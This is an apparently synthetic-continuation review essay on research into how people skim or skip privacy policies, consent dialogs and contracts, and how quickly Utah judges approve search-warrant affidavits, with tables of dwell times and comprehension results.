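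The skimmers spent more time on text near the start of a paragraph, near the top of a page and on the earlier pages of a document. Duggan and Payne, in *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), explained this pattern with a rule in which skimmers read until they stop getting new information fast enough, then skip ahead. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough without searching for the best one. Readers can follow the rule without an overview of the document because they only need to sense how much the current passage is adding.

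People seem to do something similar when they have several texts to read. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne gave learners limited time and a set of relevant online texts. Most commonly, the learners came to favour some texts without comparing them. They spent more of their time on easier texts when time was short, and moved towards harder ones when their goals were more demanding.

This rule would lead people to abandon privacy policies quickly. Policies are hard to read, so readers learn little per second, and they learn almost nothing at first if a policy opens with a general assurance that the company values their privacy. A clause in the middle of a long paragraph would be among the last things a skimmer saw. People signing up for a website may give up much sooner than Duggan and Payne's participants, who skimmed because they had too little time to read everything. People signing up usually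 have the time but want to get past the document.

Skimmers also use headings to decide what to skip. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) argues that companies can make a disclosure hard to find by placing it under a heading such as "Your California Privacy Rights", because readers who live elsewhere will assume the section doesn't concern them, even if it contains information that does. The argument draws on earlier research on selective reading and fits the satisficing rule, since a heading lets people judge a passage worthless before reading it.

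### A short policy on the screen

Steinfeld (2016), in *I agree to the terms and conditions*, used an eye-tracker to find out whether people read a privacy policy more carefully when it appears by default. Both groups were about to take a survey. One group saw the 451-word policy on the screen automatically. The other group, of 64 people, could agree without seeing it or click a link to read it, and 13 of them (20.3 per cent) clicked.

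That access rate is close to the 22 per cent of older adults who opened NameDrop's privacy policy, but well above the 7.3 per cent in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, an online experiment in which 88 of 1,200 people prompted to view a terms-of-service agreement did so. Those 88 kept the documents open for an average of 22.9 seconds, long enough to read about 91 words, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Steinfeld likewise found that people who clicked the link tended to skim, which is a little surprising because people who choose to open a policy ought to be the ones who care most about it.

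The participants who saw the policy by default spent about a minute on it, and they knew more afterwards about how the researchers would use their data. Steinfeld describes this as fairly careful reading. But reading all 451 words in that time would require a speed of about 450 words a minute, which is the rate Carver gave for skimming. That is nearly twice Brysbaert's average of 238 and about 1.5 times the speed of the fastest of his typical adults. At 238 words a minute, the policy would take 1 minute 54 seconds, so the average participant had time to read just over half of it.

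The average would still be a minute if half the group had read every word at an ordinary pace and the other half had given up after six seconds. Some participants may therefore have read the policy properly, but they cannot all have done so. On average, they skimmed, though far more thoroughly than NameDrop's participants did.

The difference in knowledge is also weak evidence of careful reading. Four-fifths of the comparison group never saw the policy, so even a glance at it would have given someone an advantage over them. The comparison better supports a more modest conclusion, that people learn more from a policy they can see than from one behind a link.

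*Bolder is Better* (2021), a paper on privacy notices, takes the minute that Steinfeld's participants spent on a policy as a sign that people read shorter texts in more detail. That may be right, but people probably read more carefully in a laboratory with an eye-tracker. *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* measured how long 38 participants kept open an online consent form of 481 or 554 words, slightly longer than Steinfeld's policy. The average was 26 seconds, less than half as long as in Steinfeld's study, and the range was 3 to 212 seconds. Twenty-six seconds is enough to read about 100 words.

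Participants in the main part of that study, whom the researchers did not time, remembered very little of the form. One version said the researchers would share the study's data under an open data policy, and the other didn't mention the policy. Of the people whose form included it, 36.7 per cent said they remembered seeing it, but so did 34 per cent of those whose form did not, so their answers were almost useless as evidence of what they had read.

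### One policy in three layouts

Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tracked the eyes of students reading a longer policy. They combined the policies of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat into one text of about 2,000 words in nine sections and presented it in three layouts. The first was ordinary scrolling text with bold headings. The second showed only the headings, and clicking one opened its section. The third worked the same way but added a one-sentence summary under each heading.

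The researchers told students they were evaluating a new social media interface and had them complete a mock sign-up before the policy appeared. Fifty-two students took part for course credit, but four had unusable recordings. The remaining 48 had an average age of 20.6, and 41 were women.

The paper gives an average dwell time for each layout but does not make clear whether that time covers the whole policy or a single section. If it covered the whole policy, students would have looked at the scrolling version for 8 seconds, long enough to read 32 of its 2,000 words.

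The paper's own statistics suggest that the averages are for single sections. Xiao and colleagues report a correlation of .33 between dwell time and correct answers, with a p-value below .001. With only 48 observations, the p-value would be about .02. They also report a correlation of −.10 with a p-value of .043, which requires roughly 400 observations. Most likely, they treated each student's view of each section as a separate observation, since 48 students reading nine sections would give 432 observations, minus the poor-quality recordings they discarded. The last two columns of the table multiply the averages by nine on this assumption, using Brysbaert's reading rate.

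| Layout | Students | Mean dwell time | Standard deviation | Total for nine sections | Readable in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling text | 17 | 8.0 s | 16.3 s | 72 s | 285 words (14%) |
| Collapsed sections with summaries | 16 | 6.2 s | 8.6 s | 56 s | 222 words (11%) |
| Collapsed sections | 15 | 5.9 s | 16.3 s | 53 s | 210 words (10%) |

A full reading would take 8 minutes 24 seconds. The standard deviations of the dwell times are larger than the averages, and more than twice as large for two of the layouts. Since these times cannot fall below zero, a spread this wide means that most sections got very little attention and a few got a lot, so the typical time per section must have been well below the average.

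These totals are similar to those in studies of much longer and much shorter documents. Students spent an average of about a minute on Steinfeld's 451 words, perhaps 72 seconds on Xiao and colleagues' 2,000, and, among those who opened it, 73 seconds on NameDrop's privacy policy of nearly 8,000. People may spend about a minute on a policy whatever its length, and so read a larger share of a shorter one. Three studies with different participants and tasks are not enough to establish this, and the consent forms that stayed open for 26 seconds don't fit this pattern.

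Students with scrolling text generally read from top to bottom, and their attention often faded in the later sections, as Duggan and Payne's work would predict. Those with collapsed sections jumped around and skipped the most. Their fixations were shorter than the scrolling group's, which suggests they were scanning. The students who also had summaries read in a more orderly way and skipped fewer sections.

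Dwell times are harder to compare between layouts. Xiao and colleagues report that students spent significantly less time on the layout with summaries than on either of the others, yet the collapsed layout has the lowest average. Their test compares ranks, which can disagree with averages when a few people look for a very long time. But the collapsed layout had both a lower average and a wider spread than the layout with summaries, so its typical section probably got less attention than one with a summary. The students' skipping also suggests this, so the paper may have the direction reversed.

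### Whether looking longer helped

Layout made no significant difference to comprehension. Students answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, but the rate varied from 87.5 per cent for a question about personalised advertising to 27.1 per cent for one about two-factor authentication, an extra login step. Most students would know without reading any policy that social networks personalise their advertisements. The experiment had no group that answered without seeing the text, so some of the correct answers, and perhaps most, could have come from general knowledge.

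The correlation of .33 between dwell time and accuracy is better evidence that reading helped, but it is moderate, with dwell time accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Students interested in privacy might both look longer and know more beforehand, which would produce the correlation even if nobody learned anything. The p-value also overstates the certainty, because several observations from one student are not independent.

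The students also rated how carefully they had read, and the average was about 5 out of 10 in every layout. Xiao and colleagues point out that the eye-tracking data did differ between layouts, and conclude that people may overestimate their engagement with policies. It isn't clear what 5 out of 10 should mean for someone who looked at a text only long enough to read a tenth of it, but it seems high.

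The students found the collapsed layout the most satisfying and stimulating and said it gave them the most control, although their reading was the most fragmented. A company that chose its layout by asking users would therefore have picked the one in which they skipped most. Xiao and colleagues warn that an interface that feels manageable can make people think they have understood the policy when they haven't.

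### Habituation to consent dialogs

Participants in these experiments saw one policy once, but ordinary users are asked to agree to things all the time. Many researchers think the repetition itself leads users to stop looking. This decline in attention is called habituation. Javed and Shehab describe how it develops when people ignore a warning and nothing bad happens. Over time, they come to respond automatically, regardless of the warning's content. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, treat habituation and fatigue as the main reasons people click through such messages.

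The largest test took place outside the laboratory. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, which varied in three features, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The researchers recorded how quickly users responded and whether they consulted the online help, to distinguish deliberate choices from automatic ones. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made users less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more users accepted it blindly.

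Böhme and Köpsell conclude that licence agreements have presumably trained people to accept any interruption that looks like one. The setting makes this more convincing, since the users were not taking part in a laboratory task and people who choose a privacy tool probably care about privacy more than most. But the researchers did not know how many licence agreements each user had seen before. Users may also have been reasoning sensibly. Refusing a licence normally means that the program won't install, so people may accept any dialog that resembles one because they think they have no choice. Both explanations could be true, and both fit the finding that users consented less when the buttons stressed that they had a choice.

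### Forcing people to look at permissions

Javed and Shehab tested whether software could stop people skimming by refusing to continue until they looked. They studied the dialog that asks for permission to use someone's data when they install a Facebook application. They cite a finding that only 17 per cent of phone users paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In their own pilot study of 16 people, eye-tracking showed that most had not looked at the text for long enough to read it.

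Researchers built a browser extension that disabled the "Allow" and "Deny" buttons until the eye-tracker had registered about three seconds of looking at the permissions. At an ordinary reading rate, three seconds is enough to read 12 words. In the first experiment, 60 people installed three applications that supposedly tested an eye-controlled browser. The last application asked for the user's Social Security number, an American identification number that thieves can use to open accounts in someone's name. No real Facebook application requested it. A third of the participants saw the normal dialog, a third had to wait three seconds before the buttons worked, and a third had to look at the permissions.

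The second experiment tested habituation with 45 other people, who answered 30 dialogs in a row. The first 20 asked only for public profile information, and the last 10 also asked for the Social Security number.

| | Normal dialog | Three-second wait | Had to look at the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One dialog per application** | | | |
| Permissions correctly identified afterwards | 30% | 27% | 67% |
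| Mean time looking at the permissions | 1.4 s | 3.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Refused to give the Social Security number | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| **After 20 harmless dialogs** | | | |
| Permissions correctly identified afterwards | 60% | 53% | 90% |
| Mean time looking at the permissions | 1.7 s | 1.9 s | 4.0 s |
| Requests for the number refused | 20% | 29% | 32% |

The times in the table are converted from the numbers of fixations that Javed and Shehab report. They count ten fixations a second, more than twice as many as a reader's eyes make, so each one is better understood as a tenth of a second of looking.

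In the first experiment, having to look at the text more than doubled the share of permissions that people could identify. People who instead had to wait for the buttons looked at the permissions for almost as long, but identified no more of them than people with the normal dialog. They may have been resting their eyes on the text while they waited. Those who had to look at the permissions to continue knew this, which probably made them read. If so, time spent looking at an area can overstate how much of it a person has read.

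After 20 harmless dialogs, the people who had to wait looked at the permissions for only 1.9 of the three seconds. This suggests that a forced delay loses its effect on attention with repetition, though the two experiments had different participants and tasks. The people who had to look at the permissions kept looking because the software required it. They identified 90 per cent of the permissions, significantly more than the people who had to wait. They also identified more than people with the normal dialog, but that difference was not statistically significant.

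Forcing people to look had much less effect on what they decided. In the first experiment, three of the 20 people who had to look refused to hand over the number, while none of the other 40 did. That difference (p = .04) missed the stricter threshold of .016 that Javed and Shehab set because they ran several tests. With so few people, the true refusal rate among those who had to look could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. In the second experiment the refusal rates were similar (p = .75), but with 15 people in each group, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

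So the experiments show that most people who had to look at a dangerous request approved it anyway, but they don't prove that attention makes no difference to decisions. When the researchers revealed the purpose of the study, most participants said they had noticed the request and thought it strange. Some believed the applications wouldn't work otherwise, and others trusted the experimenter. Their claims to have noticed deserve some scepticism, because people with the normal dialog had identified less than a third of the permissions a few minutes earlier. But the reasons they gave are plausible, and would apply less outside a laboratory, where there is no experimenter to trust.

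Javed and Shehab describe a similar study of the dialog for logging in to other sites with a Facebook account. Eye-tracking showed that participants who saw the actual personal data a site would receive took longer to read the dialog, but they were no more likely than the others to refuse.

Other designs try to prevent habituation without an eye-tracker. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared five ways of drawing attention to text in a dialog. The two that remained effective as people became more habituated made them either move the mouse over the text or type it out. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found from brain scans and mouse movements that people habituated less to a warning that changes its appearance each time than to an ordinary one.

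### Alerting people who have not read

Toreini, Langner and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to whole documents in *EyeTC*. Their software uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which passages of a contract a person has looked at. If someone agrees without having read enough, the software warns them and then highlights the passages they missed.

The researchers tested the highlighting on 62 university students in a laboratory. After an unrelated task that served as a cover story, the students could enter a lottery for 20 euros if they accepted 914 words of terms and conditions. The accept button worked only after they scrolled to the end. They were all then warned about the importance of reading legal documents and had to visit the terms a second time, but only half of them saw the highlighting. The students then took a test of 15 multiple-choice questions.

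| | Warning only | Warning and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 125 s | 122 s |
| Second visit | 38 s | 144 s |
| Total | 163 s | 266 s |
| Correct answers out of 15 | 8.8 | 10 |

On the first visit, the students went through the text at about 450 words a minute, the same speed as Steinfeld's participants. The software detected nobody who had read the terms closely. The students spent two minutes on the text, much longer than most people spend on a contract, so scrolling, a small prize and the laboratory setting seem to have led them to skim the terms thoroughly rather than read them.

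The general warning had little effect, since students who received only the warning went back to the text for just 38 seconds. Those who were also shown which passages they had missed went back for almost four times as long. Toreini and colleagues estimate that the whole text takes 196 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, but at that speed it would take 219 seconds, and at Brysbaert's average speed 230. By any of these figures, the typical student with highlighting spent enough time in total (266 seconds) to read everything once, while the typical student with only the warning (163 seconds) did not.

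Highlighting increased students' time on the terms more than their understanding. Students with highlighting spent 63 per cent longer in total and answered 1.2 more questions correctly, a statistically significant difference. They still got a third of the questions wrong. They may have spent part of the extra time checking highlighted passages without learning much from them, as happened with the people who waited in front of the permission dialog.

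The researchers also can't confirm that the highlighting marked the right passages. Webcams are less accurate than dedicated eye-trackers and sensitive to movement, so the students had to sit still. The evaluation measured time with mouse clicks and did not use the eye-movement data. Students might have responded the same way to randomly highlighted passages, and a third group that saw random highlighting would have tested this.

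Both groups of students reported strong privacy concerns about eye-tracking. The people most worried about what a company does with their data are likely the least willing to let it watch them through a webcam while they read.

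## Whether shorter and more visible notices get read

Any company could shorten a notice or put it where people will see it, but that may not help much if Marotta-Wurgler is right that people skip fine print mainly because they expect to gain little by reading it. Researchers have tested dozens of redesigned notices, and their results seem to conflict because the studies compared and measured different things.

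### A notice of 55 words

In *Bolder is Better*, three researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences asked members of a German online panel to try a fictional fitness-tracking app and comment on it. Its privacy notice was only 54 or 55 words long, which takes about 14 seconds to read at Brysbaert's average speed. Some participants could reach the notice only through a link, some saw it on its own screen, and others saw each of its four statements at the bottom of the screen that introduced the related feature. A control group saw no notice.

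The researchers also varied what the notice disclosed. In the harmless version, the app encrypted location data and kept it on the phone. In the risky version, it stored the data unencrypted in the cloud, shared it with advertisers, and sent users' spoken words to servers in Russia that never deleted them.

Afterwards, the 2,274 participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about what the app did with data. The control group could only guess, so the researchers adjusted the other groups' scores for correct guesses.

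| Where the notice appeared | Extra time in the app, harmless / risky | Correct answers beyond guessing, harmless / risky | Both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a link | None | Too few readers to compare | 0.09 |
| Embedded in the feature screens | 1.7 s / 3.2 s | 0.91 / 1.31 | 1.10 |
| On its own screen | 7.8 s / 11.2 s | 1.84 / 2.64 | 2.24 |

Only 16 of the 652 people in the link groups (2.5 per cent) opened the notice. Its length cannot have put off the others, because they would have had to open it to see how short it was. When the notice had its own screen, people spent enough time there to read 57 per cent of the harmless version or 81 per cent of the risky one. They spent only enough time on the embedded statements to read 12 to 23 per cent. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to notice information more when it appeared beside the feature it concerned.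 They concluded that a notice may have to interrupt people somewhat to get their attention.

They also concluded that people remember risky practices better, probably because such practices surprise them. The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest, because the control group guessed 2.80 of the harmless practices correctly but only 1.35 of the risky ones, so people who saw the risky notice had more left to learn. When each notice had its own screen, the harmless one closed 35 per cent of the gap between the control group's score and a perfect score, and the risky one closed 40 per cent.

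The notice's content more clearly affected what people thought of the app. Willingness to use the app fell by about one point on a six-point scale when the risky notice had its own screen, and by about 0.6 when the statements were embedded. The harmless notice made no significant difference wherever it appeared. This gives companies with alarming practices a reason to keep their notices behind a link, and companies with good practices gain little by displaying theirs.

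The researchers excluded 442 people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check, and those people had probably read the least. The remaining participants shared no real data and only said whether they would use the app. The scores are therefore probably higher than a real app would achieve, but this affects every version of the notice and doesn't explain the differences between them.

### Eighteen changes to six documents

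The Behavioural Insights Team tested a wider range of designs in 2018, in six online experiments for the British government. The 7,953 participants matched the British population in age, sex and region. Each took part in two experiments. In each, they saw either a control version or one of three altered versions of a fictitious company's terms or privacy policy, then answered eight questions. The team told them about the questions in advance and paid them about 10p for each correct answer.

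The table shows the change in correct answers relative to the control group. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The smallest percentages are calculated from the team's regression results.

| Document and participants | Control version | Change | Opened the full text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop's terms, 1,812 | Link | Full terms in a scrolling box | Shown to everyone | +26% |
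| | | Four key terms with icons | n.s. | +34% |
| | | Four key terms as questions and answers | n.s. | +36% |
| Shop's privacy policy, 1,832 | Link | Label saying "5 min read" | 33%, up from 16% | +14% |
| | | Reader's name and "you are in control" | 20%, up from 16% (n.s.) | +22% |
| | | Warning that this was the last chance to read | 23%, up from 16% | +20% |
| Price-comparison site's privacy policy, 1,867 | Paragraph of key points and a link | Key points folded under seven headings | n.s. | −4% (n.s.) |
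| | | Pop-up explanations as people filled in a form | n.s. | +9% |
| | | Key points with icons | n.s. | +7% |
| Social network's privacy policy, 1,867 | Full text, about 1,900 words | Icons throughout | Shown to everyone | −8% |
| | | Boxes explaining how it affects a character called Sam | Shown to everyone | −2% (n.s.) |
| | | Boxes for opting in and out | Shown to everyone | −5% (n.s.) |
| Mobile phone contract, 2,442 | Full text, 1,440 words | Cut to 700 words | Shown to everyone | +1% (n.s.) |
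| | | Cut to 700 words, with emoji | Shown to everyone | +2% (n.s.) |
| | | Cut to 700 words, with a summary table | Shown to everyone | +2% (n.s.) |
| Room-sharing site's terms, 2,442 | Full text, about 1,000 words | Shorter words and sentences | Shown to everyone | 0% (n.s.) |
| | | Four worked examples | Shown to everyone | +1% (n.s.) |
| | | Slider showing cancellation charges | Shown to everyone | −3% (n.s.) |

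The large gains all came from the two experiments in which the control group had only a link. When the control group could already see the key points, the best design added 9 per cent, and when it could see the whole document, no design helped overall. Showing people the text therefore helped much more than rewriting text they could already see.

The mobile phone contract is the best test of length. Halving it raised the average score by 0.04 of a question, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about a quarter of a question. But the participants knew that a paid quiz was coming, so unlike ordinary customers, they had a reason to get through the longer version. The result shows that cutting 740 words doesn't make a contract much easier to understand for someone who is trying, but the test didn't measure whether people who would otherwise skip a contract would read a shorter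 one.

The "5 min read" label doubled the share of people who opened the shop's privacy policy, so some people evidently skip policies because they expect them to take longer. Two-thirds still didn't open it, even though they could earn money by learning what it contained. The reward was small, about 50p for five minutes' reading if someone went from three correct answers to eight. Few companies could honestly use the same label, because five minutes is enough for only about 1,200 words, and the average 2021 policy in Wagner's collection would take 18 minutes. The Behavioural Insights Team left open whether a label with a longer time would put people off.

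Higher scores in that experiment are not good evidence of more reading. The wording that addressed people by name raised the average score by a fifth, the largest gain of any version, but it raised the share who opened the policy by only four percentage points. So few extra readers could hardly have produced that gain. Among people who opened the policy, the differences between versions were not significant. Scores also differed among people who never opened it, and the team suggested that chance might be responsible.

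### What summaries leave out

People who saw a summary mostly learned what was in it. Those shown four key points from the clothes shop's terms scored 81 per cent higher than the control group on questions about those points, and no worse on questions about the other terms. They opened the full text about as often as people who had seen no summary.

People who saw the summary table above the phone contract scored 7 per cent higher on the five questions it answered and 7 per cent lower on the three it didn't. Their total score was no better than the control group's, but they reported more confidence in their understanding and more trust in the company. A privacy label is a similar summary, which sets out a company's main practices in a short standard panel, as a nutrition label does for food. If it works in the same way, what most customers know will depend on what the label's designers choose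 to include.

Layered notices, which show headings and reveal the text on a click, did worse. On the price-comparison site, people shown the layered notice had to click seven times to see all the key points that the control group could read in one paragraph. They scored 8 per cent lower on those points, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Similarly, in an eye-tracking study by Xiao and colleagues, students skipped the most text when the sections were collapsed.

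Plain language had the least visible effect. The Behavioural Insights Team rewrote the room-sharing terms, lowering their reading level from the first year of college to about US eighth grade, but the average score did not change. Scores rose by 17 per cent among the 599 people with no qualifications above GCSE, the exams British pupils take at about 16. This may be a real benefit for those who need it most, but the team looked for it only after seeing the data, and the difference disappeared when the group included people with A-levels, the exams taken at about 18.

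The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) concluded from the three experiments in which everyone saw the full document that it is difficult to improve people's understanding of a full-length policy. In its guide for businesses, the team (2019) recommends scrolling text boxes, questions and answers, icons for key terms and reading-time labels, but lists shorter terms, simpler language and summary tables as techniques with mixed evidence.

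### What people expect to find

People may skip even a visible notice because of what they expect it to say. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) asked 182 American undergraduates about the agreements they click through online, and 80 per cent said they didn't really read them. When asked why, 31 per cent of this group mentioned length, 30 per cent said that all agreements were the same, 23 per cent said that they had no choice but to accept, 19 per cent thought the terms irrelevant to them, and 19 per cent didn't care. Very few complained that the text was incomprehensible.

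People who believe that agreements are all the same can't be basing that on much knowledge of them. Students who used iTunes correctly answered an average of two out of six questions about its terms, and those who said they did some reading did no better than the rest.

Plaut and Bartlett then tested whether changing these beliefs would change behaviour. They invited 257 students to register on a fictional music website, supposedly to test its usability, and analysed the results of 240. Half saw a close copy of the iTunes terms in a small scrolling window, and the other half saw a bullet-point summary with a link to the full terms. A sentence on the registration page, just before the agreement, also varied.

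Students who read that the site's terms differed from other sites' spent about 62 seconds longer on the long agreement than students who saw a standard sentence. Being able to change the terms added 24 seconds, and a statement that the terms were relevant to the students added 14 seconds. Neither a claim that over 80 per cent of users read the terms carefully nor the name of a reputable company made a significant difference.

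Despite the extra reading, none of the sentences raised scores on a 14-question quiz by much. Sixty-two seconds is enough to read about 250 words, a small part of a long contract. But students who saw the summary answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 57 per cent for those who saw the long version. Guessing alone would give 43 per cent. If students guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, those with the long version knew about a quarter of the answers and those with the summary nearly half.

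The results for the summary also show that reading time can be misleading. With the standard sentence, students spent longer on the summary than on the full agreement. When the sentence gave them a reason to read, students with the summary finished sooner than those with the full agreement but still understood more.

Thirteen students refused the agreement, ten who had seen the summary and three who had not. The simplest test of that difference was not statistically significant (p = .09), and the numbers are small. Still, all thirteen said they had read the terms, and in interviews afterwards those who refused objected to particular provisions, especially the sharing of their personal information. Plaut and Bartlett acknowledge that novelty may explain some of their results, because an agreement in an unfamiliar format may attract attention only until people get used to it.

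### When nothing changed

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure doesn't work, so the two circulated a draft before collecting any data, to reassure readers that they had not designed the study to produce the result they expected.

University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the experiment, in which respondents took an online survey about their risky sexual behaviour, presented as supporting research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, a control group saw a blank screen and everyone else saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. The versions followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to different degrees. The best version stated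 plainly that the researchers would sell respondents' answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure.

The design of the policy affected neither how well participants understood their rights nor how much personal information they disclosed. Participants were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen a blank screen. The policy included a promise to sell their sexual histories to insurers, so probably few of them had read and understood it.

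Ben-Shahar (2017) later told a committee of the US Congress that simplified disclosures about data privacy "will have no effect" on consumers or on the companies that collect their information. His experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because he and Chilton tested different presentations of one policy in one survey. The fitness app's users became less willing to use it when a short notice shown on its own screen described risky practices.

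### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. The fitness-app researchers and the Behavioural Insights Team found their largest gains when they compared visible text with a link that most people ignored. Ben-Shahar and Chilton mainly compared versions of a policy that was already on people's screens, as did the Behavioural Insights Team in the experiments where none of its redesigns raised the average score. Plaut and Bartlett's summary is the exception, since it improved understanding of a text that everyone could see. But their students were not expecting a quiz and were choosing between a few bullet points and a full-length contract, whereas the phone customers chose between 700 and 1,440 words and knew that correct answers would earn them money.

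The studies also measure different outcomes. To recall a practice a few minutes later, people only need to have read a sentence, but to choose differently because of it, they must also care about the practice and have an alternative. Spurlino (2024) proposes measuring the complexity of disclosures in an experiment based on a model of the consumer's decision, which is closer than a memory test to what notice and consent requires.

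People who understand a notice may still not feel free to object. In an experiment, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of social media and email excerpts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. Some excerpts were vague, and others spelled out practices such as scanning the content of emails. The participants seemed to read closely, but the level of detail made no measurable difference. Many believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even after reading a version that courts or lawyers had judged too vague to authorise them.

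The consequences of refusing also varied between the experiments. Participants lost nothing by saying they would not use an imaginary fitness app. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents could have withheld their answers, but they had already started a survey that seemed to serve medical research, which may have made refusing feel unhelpful. Some of Javed and Shehab's participants approved the request for their Social Security number because they thought the application wouldn't work otherwise.

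Plaut and Bartlett's music site let some students change individual terms for a fee, rather than only accept or refuse the agreement. Nine did so, and five of them paid to stop the site sharing their personal information. According to the article's discussion, about half of the students with this option changed something. But the study spread 240 students over twelve versions, so about 40 would have had the option, and nine is closer to a quarter. No student who had the option refused the agreement.

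## How long paid reviewers spend before they approve

Most people in the studies so far had little to gain by reading. Reviewers, who must approve something before it takes effect, are paid to read it and have a duty to do so. They are therefore a good test of whether people skip long documents only because reading isn't worth their while. Review times are available for judges who approve search warrants in Utah and for doctors who approved denials of insurance claims at the American insurer Cigna. Both groups were quick, but there is much stronger evidence that the doctors approved things without reading them.

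### Search warrants in Utah

American police generally need a judge's permission, called a warrant, to search a home or a phone. An officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Utah moved this process online in 2008. The officer fills in a template, the on-call judge gets a text message or email at any hour, and the system records to the second when the judge opens the application and when they decide.

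*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to analyse 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Of the applications that officers did not withdraw, judges approved 93 per cent on first submission and 98 per cent eventually.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
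|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 57 s | 2 min 50 s | 5 min 13 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s | 11 min 58 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 30 s | 6 min 32 s | 19 min 6 s |
| All | 33,465 | 57 s | 3 min 3 s | 5 min 54 s |

Judges finished 3,684 reviews, or 11 per cent, in a minute or less. Like time on page, the recorded times are upper limits on reading time, because they also include any edits to the warrant and the clicks needed to issue it.

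The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which takes 4 minutes 7 seconds to read at Brysbaert's average speed. A judge reading at that speed would get through about two-thirds of it in the median approval time. Some approvals took a minute or less, but even the shortest approved affidavit had 279 words, too many to finish in a minute at that speed.

Judges may well read affidavits faster than the average adult reads non-fiction, because law students read court opinions faster than lay readers do and affidavits follow a familiar pattern. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore compared each review with speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. In a substantial share of reviews, the judge could not have finished the affidavit even at 650, which is closer to scanning than to reading. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That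 share depends on the assumed reading speed, and nobody has measured how fast judges read affidavits.

When the researchers controlled for other features of the warrant and the judge, they also found that judges spent about one more minute on an affidavit for every extra 600 words, which is only enough time to scan the extra text. There was almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (r = 0.069), but a few very long approvals can distort that figure. Even after the researchers removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours, the longest remaining approval lasted 43 hours, presumably because a judge opened the application and left it.

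### Explanations for the speed

Judges and lawyers who saw early results offered several reasons why a short review might be proper. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are urgent and nearly identical to one another. Officers investigating a group may submit the same facts several times with different names. A judge who has already refused an application need only check that the officer has fixed the problem. The researchers tested each explanation by changing which approvals they counted.

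| Approvals counted | Number | Median review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29,809 | 2 min 50 s |
| Drink-driving only | 6,256 | 1 min 58 s |
| All except drink-driving | 23,553 | 3 min 11 s |
| Without affidavits closely resembling another | 15,967 | 2 min 38 s |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2 min 53 s |

Judges reviewed drink-driving warrants faster, as they had said, but excluding those warrants raised the median review time by only 21 seconds. Excluding affidavits that closely resembled another one slightly lowered the median, though by the judges' explanation it should have risen.

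A better defence is that judges can skip parts of an affidavit. Every application repeats standard wording and includes what the researchers call a "hero statement" about the officer's training and experience. When the researchers used software to pick out only the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words, which takes just under two minutes to read at an average speed. A judge who read only the facts could therefore have finished them within the median approval time and had almost a minute left to think. For the typical warrant, the times are compatible with a competent review, though they leave little time to reread or resolve doubts.

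This defence mostly fails for the fastest reviews. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. The median time was 43 seconds, and the median affidavit had 1,008 words, 438 of them facts. Reading only the facts in that time would require reading about 610 words a minute. These affidavits were about as long as the rest and about as likely to resemble another, so brevity and repetition don't explain the speed. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

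Prosecutors review many warrant applications before submission, which could help explain why judges' reviews are short. Among approved warrants, there was no statistically significant difference in review time between applications that lawyers had seen and those they hadn't. Across all decisions, judges spent nearly two minutes longer on the ones lawyers had seen. The researchers suspect that lawyers get involved mainly in complicated cases, so the comparison can't rule out screening as part of the explanation. Officers also learn what judges want and have little reason to submit a hopeless application.

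Differences between judges are harder to dismiss. About twenty had a median review time of two minutes or less, including a few at around one minute. In the most extreme cases, judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in their district. Approval rates in the same district could range from nearly 100 per cent to below 80. Judges take turns on call, so over time they should receive similar applications, and probably not all of them gave those applications the attention they needed. Some police officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did, lenient judges received more than their share of weak applications, and judges may differ more in strictness than in approval rates.

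Judges were about 13 seconds faster for each year they had served, which could reflect skill or habituation. Former defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges, which doesn't fit the idea that quick judges are simply deferring to the police.

Reviewers were also this fast before the software existed. In 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues published observations of 84 warrant proceedings, where the median time was 2 minutes 12 seconds.

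### The dispute over the average

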